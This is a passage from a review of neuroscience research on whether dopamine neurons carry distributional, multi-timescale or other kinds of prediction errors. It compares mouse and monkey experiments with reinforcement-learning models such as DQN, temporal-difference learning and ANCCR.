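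For the gamble on 2 or 6, a cell with σ = 2 has signals of 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. A reward of about 3.1 produces the same signal, so the cell reverses there. A cell with σ = 10 reverses at about 4.2. The cells have different reversal points even though they all weight positive and negative errors equally. With n = 2, the reversal point cannot exceed about 4.5 for any σ, whereas an expectile can be arbitrarily close to 6 if its ratio is extreme enough. Larger values of n raise the limit.

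In simulations of the water task, Louie's simulated cells had varied reversal points and asymmetries, the two were correlated, and the decoding procedure recovered the rewards. The simulations made all seven reward sizes equally likely, but the mice received some sizes more often than others. Louie proposes normalisation mainly as a way for the brain to do distributional learning. Cells would only need reward inputs of different strengths, which is biologically plausible. But the model also shows that the asymmetry can arise without separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Schütt and colleagues mention another alternative, the Laplace code of Tano, Dayan and Pouget, in which asymmetry also comes from S-shaped responses.

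These models weaken a common argument against the view that dopamine neurons encode only the average reward. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* argues that such a code would not produce the systematic asymmetries seen in dopamine cells. This is true of an ordinary learner in which all cells share one prediction and one response curve. But in Louie's model, each cell learns only the average of its own transformed version of reward, and the asymmetries still appear. The population then contains information about the whole distribution, whether or not the brain uses it.

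### What would separate the accounts

All three models fit much the same mouse data, so another good fit to those 40 cells would do little to distinguish between them. A better test would track the same cells while the distribution of rewards changes.

| Account | Why cells respond asymmetrically | What should happen when the rewards change |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional learning | Each cell weights good and bad errors differently | Reversal points move, but cells keep their order of optimism |
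| Efficient coding | The resting rate falls at different heights on S-shaped curves | Midpoints follow the new rewards, and curves steepen where rewards are concentrated |
| Normalisation | Cells transform reward differently before learning | Cells keep their order, but their asymmetries change with the size of the rewards |

The order of the cells therefore can't distinguish distributional learning from normalisation. Telling them apart requires measuring each cell's τ under several reward distributions. In the simplest distributional model, τ is a fixed property of the cell, so multiplying every reward by four should move the cell's reversal point but leave τ almost unchanged. Louie predicts that τ will shift. An experimenter would need enough reward sizes on both sides of every reversal point to measure both slopes, and would have to allow for how the animal values larger drops.

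The macaque experiment comes closest to testing whether a cell's asymmetry, τ, is fixed, because it recorded the same cells under two reward distributions. But it used only three reward sizes, and Schütt and colleagues compared each cell's overall slope, not its asymmetry. The result supports a code that adapts to the spread of rewards, but it doesn't show whether τ changes. In 2024, Schütt and colleagues still listed distinguishing between the possible learning rules as future work.

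Later recordings complicate such a test. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, also found that firing varied among dopamine cells, but individual cells combined signals about reward with signals about behaviour. Distributional coding also depended on which part of the striatum a cell projected to. Eshel and colleagues recorded in one small region without identifying where the cells projected, so their sample may not represent dopamine cells in general. A study of τ would also have to rule out differences in movement.

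Depression might provide a natural experiment. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) proposes that the illness selectively silences the most optimistic dopamine cells, and predicts that recordings would show too few cells with high τ. Such a shortage would support a link between these cells and mood, but would not by itself rule out normalisation, because stronger reward inputs would also lower τ in Louie's model.

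Manipulating the cells directly would test the theory more decisively. Dabney and colleagues suggested using light to activate only cells with a particular level of optimism, which should change the distribution an animal learns and therefore its choices between safe and risky rewards. They listed this prediction as untested. The method used in the mouse recordings makes dopamine cells light-sensitive regardless of their optimism, so the experiment would also need a way to target cells with the chosen level.

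## How far does distributional coding extend in the brain?

In the theory, errors from dopamine cells correct predictions that other cells store. If different dopamine cells carry different errors, the cells they train should store different predictions. The striatum, dopamine's main target, is the obvious place to look for these. Researchers have also looked in the frontal cortex of monkeys, and have asked whether dopamine cells differ in how they treat a reward's delay as well as its size.

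### The striatum

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, taught thirsty mice to expect either a fixed reward or a gamble with the same average. Two odours meant no water, two others meant 4 μl, and the last two meant 2 or 6 μl with equal chance. Using two odours for each outcome let the team separate responses to the expected reward from responses to a particular smell.

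In their 2024 preprint, the team describes recording 13,997 neurons from 12 mice over 71 sessions, using Neuropixels probes, thin shafts that pick up many cells at once. The mice licked more after the rewarded odours than after the others, but equally for the fixed and variable ones. Their faces, whiskers, pupils and running didn't reliably differ between the two either. A difference in neural activity is therefore unlikely to reflect a preference or a movement. But nothing in the mice's behaviour showed that they used, or even knew about, the difference between the fixed and variable odours.

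In the last second before the water, the strongest pattern of activity across the cells separated rewarded from unrewarded odours and accounted for about 73% of the variation between odours. The next strongest pattern accounted for 10%, and the fixed and variable odours differed along it. The team also trained a classifier to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour, then tested it on the other two. It did better than chance, so part of the difference between fixed and variable odours did not depend on the particular smell.

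Some individual cells consistently fired more for the variable odours and others for the fixed ones, but there were fewer of these cells than responses to particular odours alone would produce. The evidence for variance coding therefore comes from the pattern of activity across many cells, and there is no sign of a specialised group of cells that tracks variance.

### Opposed D1 and D2 cells

Lowet and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of the two main types of striatal cell, in which D1 cells strengthen their inputs mostly after positive errors and D2 cells mostly after negative ones. This exaggerates existing differences between dopamine cells, so D1 cells end up with optimistic predictions and D2 cells with pessimistic ones. Unlike D1 activity, D2 activity falls as the predicted reward rises. In the model, it equals a constant minus the cell's prediction.

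Suppose a D1 cell has τ = 0.75, a D2 cell has τ = 0.25, and the constant is 8. Their predictions are expectiles of the reward, as before:

| Odour | D1 prediction and activity | D2 prediction | D2 activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Always 4 μl | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 or 6 μl | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Both cells are more active for the variable odour than for the fixed one, so average firing should be slightly higher for variable odours, and it was. The model also predicts that the variable odour is further than the fixed odour from the no-water odour in the D1 cell (5 steps against 4), but closer in the D2 cell (3 against 4).

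Electrodes don't show which cells are D1 and which are D2, so the team tested this by imaging. They made one type of cell at a time fluoresce when active, and recorded 945 D1 cells in four mice and 1,106 D2 cells in four others. They imaged the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, where electrode recordings had shown the clearest distributional coding. Activity in both types distinguished fixed from variable odours, and the distances along the main pattern of activity differed between the types as the model predicted. The D2 cells were more mixed than the D1 cells.

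To test whether this coding depends on dopamine, the team injected a toxin into one side of the striatum before training, which killed dopamine cells that project there. They later recorded from both sides in five mice. Activity distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours equally well on both sides, but distinguished fixed-reward from variable-reward odours less well on the damaged side. To explain why the signal for the average was preserved, the team suggests that some dopamine cells may have survived, that the healthy side may have passed on the average through the cortex, or even that learning the average may not need dopamine. The variance signal was also much smaller than the signal for the average to begin with, so it may have been easier to disrupt.

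The damaged side was also worse at identifying odours. Lowet and colleagues compare this with artificial agents whose networks learn better features when they predict a distribution. But most of the extra mistakes were confusions between fixed and variable odours, and losing information about variance could be enough to cause those.

The receptors also let experimenters genetically target optimistic and pessimistic predictors separately, which they can't do in dopamine cells. During the wait between odour and water, the team used light to activate D1 or D2 cells in 12 mice and to silence them in 13. In the model, they fixed the affected predictions at the bottom or top of the reward range, averaged all the predictions, and compared the change in that average with the change in licking. The model reproduced the familiar finding that D1 cells encourage an action and D2 cells suppress it, and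 it predicted how the effects differed between odours. A version with quantiles instead of expectiles did about as well, so the experiment doesn't show which statistic the cells use. Licking also measures overall expectation, so a choice between a safe and a risky reward would test more directly how the mice use the spread of possible rewards.

### Two numbers or a whole distribution?

A brain could represent variance without learning a distribution. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes an earlier model in which D1 and D2 cells together learn just two numbers, the average reward and its spread. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) simulate a similar algorithm in which both cell types learn from one shared error and the predicted reward is the sum of a D1 value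 and a D2 value.

The D1 value has a learning rate of 0.15 for good surprises and 0.05 for bad ones, and the D2 value has the reverse. Once the sum has settled near 4 in the gamble on 2 or 6, a reward of 6 adds 0.3 to the D1 value and 0.1 to the D2 value. A reward of 2 takes 0.1 from the D1 value and 0.3 from the D2 value. Together, the two rewards leave the sum roughly where it was but widen the gap between the values by 0.4. The values also fade slightly at every step, which stops the gap from growing forever, and it settles at a size that depends on how much the reward varies. If the reward is always 4, fading keeps the sum slightly below 4, so every reward is a small good surprise that raises the D1 value three times as much as the D2 value. The D1 value then settles near 3 and the D2 value near 1, a narrower gap than the gamble produces with the same slow fading.

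In this model, the striatum would distinguish odours that predict fixed rewards from those that predict variable rewards even if every dopamine cell sent the same error. Comparing a fixed reward of 4 with a variable reward of 2 or 6 therefore can't establish that the striatum learns the shape of a distribution. Testing that requires reward distributions with the same average and variance but different shapes. The data record for the published study (2024) lists such a task, which compares evenly spread rewards with two-peaked ones.

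Lowet's model also implies that D1 cells should learn about rewarding cues faster than D2 cells. In *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded both types while mice learned, within one session, to tell a rewarded cue from an unrewarded one. The D1 cells became more selective in step with the animals' behaviour, while the D2 cells changed only modestly and did not track behaviour. This agrees with the prediction, but the experiment compared reward with no reward, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the distribution.

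The opposed learning rules are harder to reconcile with learning to choose actions. The known rule for D2 cells strengthens whatever activity preceded a drop in dopamine. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* shows that this prevents successful learning, because it reinforces activity linked to bad outcomes. The paper proposes a signal that activates the opposed D1 and D2 cells together once the animal has selected an action. The problem did not arise for Lowet's mice because they only had to wait for their water.

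### The anterior cingulate cortex

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024), Muller, Butler and colleagues looked for the same signs in existing recordings from macaques. In the first experiment, two monkeys chose between pictures that signalled neighbouring chances of a fixed reward, such as 0.7 and 0.9. After thousands of trials, they chose the better picture 98% of the time. Its chance of reward was always 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so each new pair was better or worse than the average of 0.6. In an ordinary learner, every cell that codes errors should treat that average as neutral.

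Of the 213 neurons from the anterior cingulate cortex, 41 coded prediction errors. Their firing rose with the chance of reward when the pictures appeared and fell with it when the outcome came, or did the reverse. Many cingulate cells fire more after every picture, good or bad, so a rise above baseline does not mean "better than expected" as it does in a dopamine cell. The team therefore defined the reversal point as the chance of reward at which a cell's response crossed its average. On this measure, a cell that responds strongly only to a 0.9 chance of reward counts as optimistic.

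The reversal points differed between cells, and estimates from two random halves of the trials correlated at R = 0.44. Two different pictures signaled each chance of reward, and reversal points from one set of pictures predicted those from the other (R = 0.41), so the differences did not just reflect preferences for particular images. Optimistic cells tended to lie further forward in the region (R = 0.37). Muller and colleagues point out that brain scanners could detect a gradient on this scale, which would allow a test without electrodes.

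They measured each cell's asymmetry when the outcome came. A reward is a surprise of 0.7 after the 0.3 picture and 0.1 after the 0.9 picture. How steeply a cell's response rises with the size of the surprise gives its weighting of good surprises, and the unrewarded trials give its weighting of bad ones. Cells that weighted good surprises more tended to have higher reversal points (R = 0.41, P = 0.0079). Shared noise is unlikely to be the cause, because the two measures come from different moments in the trial. The correlation leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in reversal points unexplained.

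This evidence has the same weakness as the first results from dopamine cells. A reversal point defined in this way measures how a cell's response curve bends, and Muller and colleagues acknowledge that divisive normalisation can also bend the curve. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence because it tests learning itself.

Distributional learning requires cells to learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. A stronger response to good surprises is not enough to show this, because the cell could still learn equally from both. Suppose an optimistic cell has learning rates of 0.6 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones. When a picture that brought no reward starts to bring a reward of 1, the cell's first error is 1 and its next is 0.4. If the rewards stop once the cell fully expects them, the errors are −1 and then −0.8. The cell adjusts faster to good surprises than to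 bad ones, while a pessimistic cell does the opposite. The first experiment could not show this difference because the monkeys had nothing left to learn.

In the second experiment, two other monkeys had to track four pictures whose rewards changed every five to nine trials. Of 240 cingulate neurons, 94 coded prediction errors. Muller and colleagues fitted four models, which allowed unequal responses, unequal learning rates, both or neither, and tested them on held-out trials. The model with both did best, and the model with neither, an ordinary learner, did worst. In the 33 cells that met a stricter definition of error coding, the asymmetry in learning was stable between halves of the data (R = 0.62) and correlated with the asymmetry in response (R = 0.37, P = 0.03).

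This is some of the best evidence for the learning rule itself, since Louie's normalisation model has one ordinary learning rate per cell. But none of the four models included normalisation, and a cell that transforms reward before learning from it might also appear to have two learning rates. Comparing the two explanations directly on these recordings could help distinguish them.

The other frontal regions gave no clear result. In the first experiment, only 7 of 140 orbitofrontal neurons and 26 of 257 lateral prefrontal neurons coded prediction errors, and their reversal points showed no reliable differences. With seven cells, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the orbitofrontal result is almost uninformative. The lateral prefrontal sample had perhaps a 60% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the cingulate one. The cingulate differences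 may come from dopamine cells, or the cortex may develop them through its own learning.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted cells

The size of a reward is only part of what an animal might want to predict. A single value estimate also mixes up how large a reward is and how soon it will come. Compare a reward of 1 after one second with a reward of 1.37 after four:

| Reward | Value estimate, γ = 0.9 per second | Value estimate, γ = 0.5 per second |
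|---|---|---|
| 1 after 1 s | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.37 after 4 s | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A cell with γ = 0.9 responds equally to both rewards, but a cell with γ = 0.5 responds about six times as much to the earlier reward. The ratio of the two cells' estimates gives the delay, because it is 1.8 for a one-second delay, 1.8² for two seconds, and so on, whatever the size of the reward. Once the delay is known, the size can be calculated from either estimate.

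Two cells are not enough if the delay varies. If a reward of 1 comes after either one second or four, with equal chance, the two cells' estimates average 0.78 and 0.28. A guaranteed reward of 0.93 after about 1.7 seconds would produce the same pair. A third cell with γ = 0.7 could barely separate these cases, because its estimate would be 0.47 for the variable delay and 0.50 for the fixed one. More discount factors therefore give more information about when reward will come, but that information depends on small differences that noise can easily hide.

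In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested whether mouse dopamine cells differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In their 2023 preprint, four odours signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The team identified 78 dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area and analysed the 50 with strong enough responses. Some responded almost only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response fell gradually as the delay grew. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away keeps about 2% of its value for a cell one standard deviation below the average and about 38% for a cell one standard deviation above it.

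The variety of discount factors may also explain why people and animals usually discount hyperbolically, with value falling steeply at first and more gently later. A single discount factor produces steady discounting, in which each extra second of waiting removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Averaging several steady discounters gives a curve closer to the hyperbolic shape. If half the cells have γ = 0.9 and half have γ = 0.5, their average loses 30% of its value in the first second but only 13% of its remaining value in the fifth. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already built a model that combined many small agents, each with its own discount factor. Most individual cells in the mouse study fit steady discounting better than hyperbolic discounting, although an earlier study of monkeys had found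 the opposite.

Masset and colleagues then inferred the delay from the cells' responses, as in the two-cell example. They calculated the discount factors from half the trials and decoded the delay from the other half. The decoded delays were close to the real ones, and shuffling the cells' identities removed the match. Decoding was more accurate with many discount factors than with one for the three longer delays, but not for the shortest.

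The same mice also watched a virtual corridor move past until water arrived after about seven seconds. As the reward approached, firing rose in 53 of 90 cells and fell in 32. Different discount factors can produce both patterns. Suppose the value estimate rises from 0.8 to 1 over one second. A cell with γ = 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.1, while a cell with γ = 0.5 has an error of 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3. This explanation assumes that the cells share one value estimate, but a version in which they shared only an expectation about timing worked similarly.

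The team recorded 43 of the cells in both tasks on the same day, and the discount factors from the two tasks correlated at r = 0.45. The tasks have little in common besides the water, so the discount factor is probably a fairly stable property of a cell. It may depend partly on where the cell sends its signal. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals reflect rewards over the longest periods in the lower striatum and over the shortest in the upper outer part.

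### A map of size and delay

If dopamine cells differ in how optimistic their predictions are and how far ahead they predict, together they could predict how much reward will come and when. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) tests this in 43 dopamine cells from six mice, with 29 of the cells coming from just two animals. Four odours signalled 4.5 μl of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. A fifth signalled water after 3 seconds, in an amount that varied between trials but averaged 4.5 μl. Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

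The cells again had a range of discount factors. Sousa also found information about reward size in their responses to the odours, whereas Dabney and colleagues had decoded it only from responses to the reward itself. Discounting can hide this information, because a cell that responds weakly to an odour may be pessimistic or may discount steeply. After Sousa corrected for each cell's discounting, the responses to the fifth odour correlated with the reversal points measured when the water arrived. Sousa could then decode a map of likely reward sizes and delays from less than half a second of activity after an odour. An animal could use this information because it is available before the reward arrives.

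Calling the result a "map" slightly overstates what the experiment could test. Sousa obtained the map by multiplying a distribution of reward sizes by a distribution of delays, which leaves out which sizes go with which delays. For example, one odour could predict either a small reward soon or a large one later, and another either a large reward soon or a small one later. If each size and each delay were equally likely after both odours, this method would give the same map for both. None of the odours in the experiment varied size and delay together, so it could not show whether dopamine cells encode the pairing.

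The decoded predictions followed the animals' expectations to some extent. The decoded delay was shorter when the mice began licking earlier. After a run of good rewards, the decoded size increased but the decoded delay did not change. These are correlations, and the mice could not choose between rewards. To show how such a map could be useful, Sousa simulated an animal that forages in three patches. When dawn cuts the time left to feed, or hunger makes large rewards more attractive, an agent with the map can weigh the same predictions differently and switch patches at once, whereas an ordinary temporal-difference learner has to learn new value estimates by trial and error.

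The experiment also changed the rewards, as a good test of the rival accounts of dopamine should. Reversal points varied much more between cells after the odour that signalled a variable amount than after the odour that signalled a fixed amount at the same delay, but the order of the cells' reversal points stayed the same. Distributional learning and normalisation both predict these results.

Sousa tested whether discount factors adjust to the delays an animal encounters, as efficient coding predicts. Late in each session, the experimenters stopped using the odour with either the longest or the shortest delay. Removing the longest delay made the cells discount delayed rewards more steeply, as predicted (p = 0.04), but removing the shortest did not reliably make them discount less steeply (p = 0.3). The expected change was smaller in the second case, so a larger sample might still reveal it.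 Adjustable discount factors can be compatible with the stable ones that Masset and colleagues found, because their correlation depends mainly on how steeply cells discount relative to one another, and that order can survive a shift in the whole population.

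## Is dopamine a reward prediction error at all?

The comparisons so far assume that dopamine cells signal a reward prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience but acknowledge that it is controversial. Some critics think dopamine carries a different kind of signal, which would make its resemblance to a temporal-difference error misleading. Others accept that dopamine signals prediction errors but have found errors about things other than reward. In that case, the comparison with artificial agents would still hold, but it would extend beyond reward.

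### Learning backwards from the reward

A temporal-difference learner starts from a cue and predicts the reward that will follow. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals instead start from the reward and search their memory for what came before it. Its model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), learns whether a cue precedes reward more often than it would by chance. In this model, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

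*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the central calculation. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades, and

association = average trace when rewards arrive − average trace over all moments

Suppose the trace averages 0.8 when rewards arrive and 0.2 overall, so the association is the difference, 0.6. An experimenter then adds an equal number of unannounced rewards at random moments, when the trace averages 0.2. The average trace at rewards falls to 0.5 and the association to 0.3, even though reward still follows every cue. If the experimenter instead stops all rewards, the average trace at rewards no longer updates, so the association persists.

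The two theories predict the same dopamine responses in most experiments. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, mice new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a reward prediction error should shrink slightly as the mice learn that the place provides sugar. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, even though they licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, after rewards stopped, the mice stopped licking in response to a cue while their dopamine response to it continued.

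The most direct test of the learning rule gave mice two cues in a row, followed by sugar water. The team suppressed dopamine cells from the second cue until the reward. According to their temporal-difference simulations, this should have prevented the mice from learning and made the response to the first cue strongly negative. But every mouse learned the task, and the response to the first cue became positive in all of them.

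If ANCCR is right, the dopamine signal is not a temporal-difference error, even in the experiments where it looks like one. Jeong and colleagues still accept prediction errors in general, since their own model includes errors about how often events occur. They also concede that they can't rule out every temporal-difference model, because theorists can make different assumptions about how an animal divides time into situations.

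The main reply to ANCCR is *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). In this study, mice that had learned that a cue predicted reward began to receive extra rewards between trials. For some mice the extra rewards came unannounced, and for others a second cue preceded them. ANCCR predicts that the response to the original cue should weaken in both groups, because many rewards now arrive without it. However, licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell only in the group with unannounced rewards.

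A temporal-difference model can reproduce this if it suitably represents the time between trials. The error at a cue shrinks if the wait beforehand has already become valuable. Recurrent neural networks trained by temporal-difference learning developed a similar representation without being given it, which weakens the objection that theorists chose the representation to fit the result.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a 2026 paper, defends ANCCR by suggesting that mice treat cues that precede the same reward as partly equivalent. Rewards signaled by the second cue would then still support the association between the first cue and reward. This is possible, but it gives ANCCR an extra assumption of its own. Experimenters could test it by changing what one cue predicts and measuring whether the response to the other changes too.

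Another 2026 paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, favours the retrospective account. It found that the amount animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. With gaps ten times as long, they need about a tenth as many rewards, so the total training time stays about the same. This rule follows from ANCCR, but not from a temporal-difference learner with a fixed learning rate, though a designer could make the rate depend on the gap.

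The two sides also disagree about whether the dopamine response moves gradually from the reward to the cue. Amo and colleagues saw this shift in mice, whereas Jeong and colleagues saw the response to the cue grow without it. Only some temporal-difference models predict a gradual shift, so failing to find one would not refute them all. A gradual shift is harder for ANCCR to explain, because it does not divide the wait between cue and reward into steps.

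### The circuit that computes the error

The strongest recent support for the standard theory is the D1 stimulation experiment by Campbell and colleagues, from Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. They used seven patterns of stimulation, including rising and falling ramps, and looked for the simplest rule that converted D1 activity into dopamine activity. Apart from scaling and smoothing, the rule was

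error = rate of change of V + ln(γ) × V

Here V is the D1 activity and γ is the discount factor. At the team's γ of 0.53 per second, ln(γ) is about −0.63. If V rises to 1 and stays there, the error jumps while V is rising and then settles at −0.63, which explains the slight dip during steady stimulation. Fixing γ at 1 worsened the predictions, and more complicated rules did not improve them.

Activating D1 cells makes dopamine cells fire, which is surprising because D1 cells are inhibitory. The team suspects that D1 cells silence other inhibitory cells, which briefly lets the dopamine cells fire before a slower inhibition takes effect. The balance between these two effects would set γ.

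Artificial stimulation can't show that the circuit matters for real rewards, so the team also silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug while mice performed an ordinary task in which odours predicted water. Dopamine cells then responded much more to predicted water and less to the odour, but their response to unpredicted water did not change. This is what should happen if the region supplies the prediction that dopamine cells compare with the reward.

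The circuit doesn't settle the dispute with ANCCR. Namboodiri, who proposed that model, told Mesa (2026) in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that the findings do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between present and previous value. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine. But the experiments show that the brain contains a circuit that can compute these errors.

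### Error or learning rate?

An agent can also learn by adjusting its policy directly, without first learning value estimates. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that mice do this when they first learn a task. In their model, one signal sets the direction of each adjustment and dopamine sets its size. Dopamine would then correspond to the learning rate rather than to the error it multiplies.

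In the experiment, mice heard a tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended. They learned to collect the water faster, partly by licking in advance. The model's error compares how quickly a mouse collects the water with how quickly it was expected to. When a mouse has licked in advance, the expectation is high, so the result tends to be slightly worse than expected, whereas it tends to be better than expected when the mouse hasn't.

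This allowed a test in which the theories make opposite predictions. Suppose the adjustment after a trial with advance licking would normally be −0.1. If dopamine sets the learning rate, doubling the dopamine changes the adjustment to −0.2, and the mouse learns to lick less. If dopamine is the error, extra dopamine signals a better outcome than expected, and the mouse should lick more.

Coddington and colleagues used light to roughly double the dopamine response to water. They did this in five mice only when the mouse had licked before the water arrived, and in six others only when it had not. The first group eventually licked less in advance than the second, as the learning-rate theory predicts. When the team repeated the first condition in new mice with longer, stronger stimulation, advance licking increased instead. Experiments that use strong stimulation may therefore show how unusually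 large amounts of dopamine affect learning, rather than how natural responses do.

If this theory is right, dopamine would not match the error signal in a DQN or in distributional learning, because both need errors that can push a prediction up or down. The broader comparison with deep reinforcement learning would still hold, because many artificial agents learn policies directly and adjust their learning rates during training.

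*Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) tested a related prediction in rats. Animals learn faster when their environment changes often, so a dopamine signal that includes the learning rate should grow at those times. The rats' behaviour showed strong changes in learning rate, but dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens did not reflect them. This is evidence against dopamine being a general learning-rate signal. The study did not repeat the mouse experiment, though, and dopamine could play a different role when an animal first learns what to do.

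Coddington and colleagues also paired a flash of light with dopamine stimulation matched to a natural reward. After five sessions, the flash evoked no detectable dopamine response (0.0 ± 0.2 standard deviations). The response to water in these mice was about 1 standard deviation, so a learned response as small as the 5% that Campbell and colleagues found with similarly matched stimulation would have been far too small to detect. The two results may not conflict, but neither explains why natural rewards produce so much more learning than matched stimulation.

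In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) trained mice to turn a wheel left or right for one-second bursts of dopamine stimulation, announced by a sound. About 20% of the recorded striatal cells came to track how valuable each choice was, so dopamine can create value signals. But these cells were least common in the nucleus accumbens, the main target of the stimulated dopamine cells, and the mice worked for the sound rather than the stimulation. The team concluded that dopamine guides choices indirectly, by making cues valuable. Models that learn values and models that learn policies fitted the mice's choices about equally well. The bursts were also much longer than the 0.15 seconds Coddington and colleagues used to imitate a natural response.

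Dopamine may affect behaviour immediately as well as through learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, another 2026 paper, reaches this conclusion from an experiment with extra cued and uncued rewards. Coddington and colleagues had found no such effect when they boosted dopamine at the cue in trained mice, which licked about 2.3 times a second with or without the boost. This matters because many of these experiments use licking to measure what an animal has learned.

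### Errors about more than reward

In the standard theory, dopamine should not respond to an unexpected change in the type of reward if the new reward is just as good. If an animal expects a chocolate drink and gets a vanilla drink it likes equally well, the reward prediction error is 0. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews experiments in rats and humans that suggest dopamine does respond to such changes, and that it helps animals learn which reward to expect as well as how good it will be.

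The standard theory is even less able to explain learning without any reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn relationships between neutral cues before any of the cues predicted reward. With no reward, r and every value estimate are 0, so the temporal-difference error is also 0. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum nevertheless followed errors in predicting the cues. Once the rats began to learn about reward, it followed errors in predicting reward too. A defender of the standard theory could treat novelty as a small reward, but that alone would not explain how the rats learned which cue follows which.

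In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals still learned to associate the cue with that particular reward, but not when the team silenced dopamine cells at the transition from reward to cue. Control experiments ruled out the possibility that the cue had become unpleasant or easy to ignore. The team concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal.

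These findings broaden the parallel between the brain and artificial agents. The brain would still learn by correcting its predictions, but it would predict what happens next as well as how much reward that brings. Artificial agents with auxiliary tasks already do something similar, though a basic DQN does not.

Another extension of the theory divides the reward prediction error among features of the situation. Kahnt and Schoenbaum cite a feature-specific model by Lee, Sagiv and others, also known as the vector model. Suppose a mouse's value estimate is the sum of one part that depends on its position and another that depends on a visual cue. If the first part rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, some dopamine cells signal 0.1 and others 0.5. The ordinary error is the sum of the two, 0.6. The cells respond differently to changes in the situation but alike to reward itself.

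*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* applies a similar idea to the upper outer striatum. Its neural network predicts reward from a stimulus and from a constant input that is present whatever the stimulus. If the stimulus contributes 0.3 to the prediction and the constant input contributes 0.5, a reward of 1 produces an ordinary prediction error of 0.2. Dopamine in this region instead matched the error based on the stimulus's contribution alone, which would be 0.7 in this example. Such partial errors directly extend temporal-difference learning and could explain why dopamine signals differ between brain regions.

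*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) describes an error that doesn't involve reward. It is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left when the predicted chance of going left was 0.5, the error is 0.5. After practice raises the prediction to 0.95, the error falls to 0.05.

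Their mice learned to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low. In the tail of the striatum (its rear end), dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording. This response shrank with practice, even after the team accounted for changes in speed and turning. In the decisive test, the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise. The mice made the same movement, but the sound no longer predicted it, and the dopamine response grew. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on the response.

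Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice gradually biased them towards repeating that choice after the same kind of sound, but it did not make them prefer the place where they received the stimulation. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it repeated its early random choices. A learner with both kinds of error did better than one with only reward prediction errors. Mice that had lost the dopamine cells projecting to the tail learned more slowly.

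Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in some of the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the threat signal and the action prediction error. Dopamine in the lower striatum behaved like a reward prediction error during the same task, so the match with reinforcement learning still holds there. But a standard DQN has no counterpart to the action prediction error, which strengthens a habit whether or not the latest action was rewarded.

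### Can a deep network learn from local errors?

Even if dopamine carries a perfect temporal-difference error, a brain may not be able to use it as a DQN does. A DQN computes one error at its output and uses backpropagation to send it back through the network layer by layer, so each layer's correction depends on the layers above it. Dopamine spreads through a patch of tissue at a roughly uniform concentration, and neuroscientists know of no way for cells in the nucleus accumbens to pass detailed corrections to one another.

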